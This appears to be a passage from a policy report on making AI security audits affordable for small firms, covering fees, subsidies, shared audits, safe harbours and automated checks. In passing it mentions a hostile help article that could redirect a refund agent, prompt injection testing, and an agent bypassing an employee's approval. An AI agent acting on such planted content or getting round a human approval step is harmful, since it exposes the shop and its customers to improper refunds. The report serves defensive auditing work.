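Researchers without an agreement with the developer also take a legal risk. Attacking a public model may break its terms of use, even if the aim is to report a flaw, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. A large audit firm can negotiate written permission and pay lawyers, but the risk may lead a doctoral student to study something else.

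### Firms without the strongest security tools

A developer that fears misuse may at first offer a model with strong hacking skills only to selected organisations. Makers of widely used software are an obvious choice, since a flaw in a browser, for example, affects millions of people. Small firms benefit when those makers fix shared packages. But nobody with access to the model will check a small firm's own code, such as the code that enforces its 30-day refund limit.

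In the code-review trial by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 sol found 54 more of the 265 flaws than GPT-5.6 sol did, or about a fifth of the total. This suggests that a firm limited to a model one version behind would miss many flaws that an attacker with a better model could find.

The developer could reduce this gap without releasing the model. It could let accredited auditors use the model on their clients' products, or run a scanning service that returns only the findings. Each firm would then have to send its private code to an outsider. The service would also need to confirm that firms own the code they submit, or attackers could use it to find flaws in other people's software.

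### Making audits affordable

One option is to scale fees to a firm's size. At 1% of revenue, the refund agent's developer would pay $20,000 for work that costs $72,400. If nobody covered the difference, the fee would pay for only ten days at $2,000 a day instead of 30, and the auditor might drop the interviews or the attacks on the knowledge base. A lower fee therefore requires either an audit that claims to cover less or funding from another source.

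The EU's AI Act already includes some relief of this kind. Bodies that assess high-risk systems must consider small firms' needs and reduce their fees in proportion to the firm's size. Small firms can also use simplified technical documents and get priority access, generally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where they develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. The fee reduction probably doesn't help the refund agent's developer, because its product is unlikely to count as high-risk. A retailer can also still demand a full private audit despite this relief.

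Sharing audits could save more. If 50 shops accept the same report on the refund agent, it costs about $1,450 per shop. Firms can also share infrastructure, such as a hosting platform that an auditor has already examined. Defense and Munitions reports that draft US defence legislation for 2026 suggested shared assessment resources and lighter checks for less sensitive contracts. A shared audit covers only what the firms have in common. If one shop raises its refund limit to $2,000 or connects the agent to its own customer database, somebody has to test that change separately.

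Subsidies keep the full audit but shift the cost to taxpayers or, through a levy, to larger companies. Paying half the price for 1,000 firms like the refund agent's developer would cost $36.2 million. The audits would take about 30,000 auditor days, or a year's work for about 136 full-time auditors. If there aren't enough auditors, the subsidy will mostly push up fees. The Pentagon's programme had that shortage, and experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. A subsidy could also attract sellers of copied reports unless the funder checked the auditors' work or chose the auditors itself.

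Automated baseline checks are the cheapest remedy. Weekly probes and a fuller run each quarter would cost the refund agent's developer about $5,800 a year, or 0.3% of its revenue, and the firm would also need time to check any failures. The checks would catch many known attacks and alert the firm when an update broke a safeguard, but they would probably have missed the hostile help article.

A firm could start with these checks and buy an expert audit only when it grows or its product becomes riskier. Emerging growth companies can similarly wait up to five years before they need an outside check on their financial controls. Audit committee members told GAO that this gave young companies time to build good controls. But according to the SEC's figures, those companies also made the most errors, so a delay for AI firms should end as soon as a product can move money or read private records.

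Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Only testers who follow established best practices would be covered, so the protection wouldn't excuse reckless attacks. A safe harbour removes some of the legal risk but provides no weights, logs or computing credits, so it would mainly help people who test public products from outside. Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a three-person firm could qualify to test prompt injection without showing that it could audit a data centre.

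Small firms can also save money by limiting what their products can do. In the illustrative plan for combining software and experts, expert review cost $8,000 a year for the help-page chatbot and $52,000 for the refund agent. A developer that can't afford the larger sum could have the agent prepare refunds for a shop employee to approve. The auditor would still need to check that the agent can't bypass the employee, and that the employee reads the requests before approving them.
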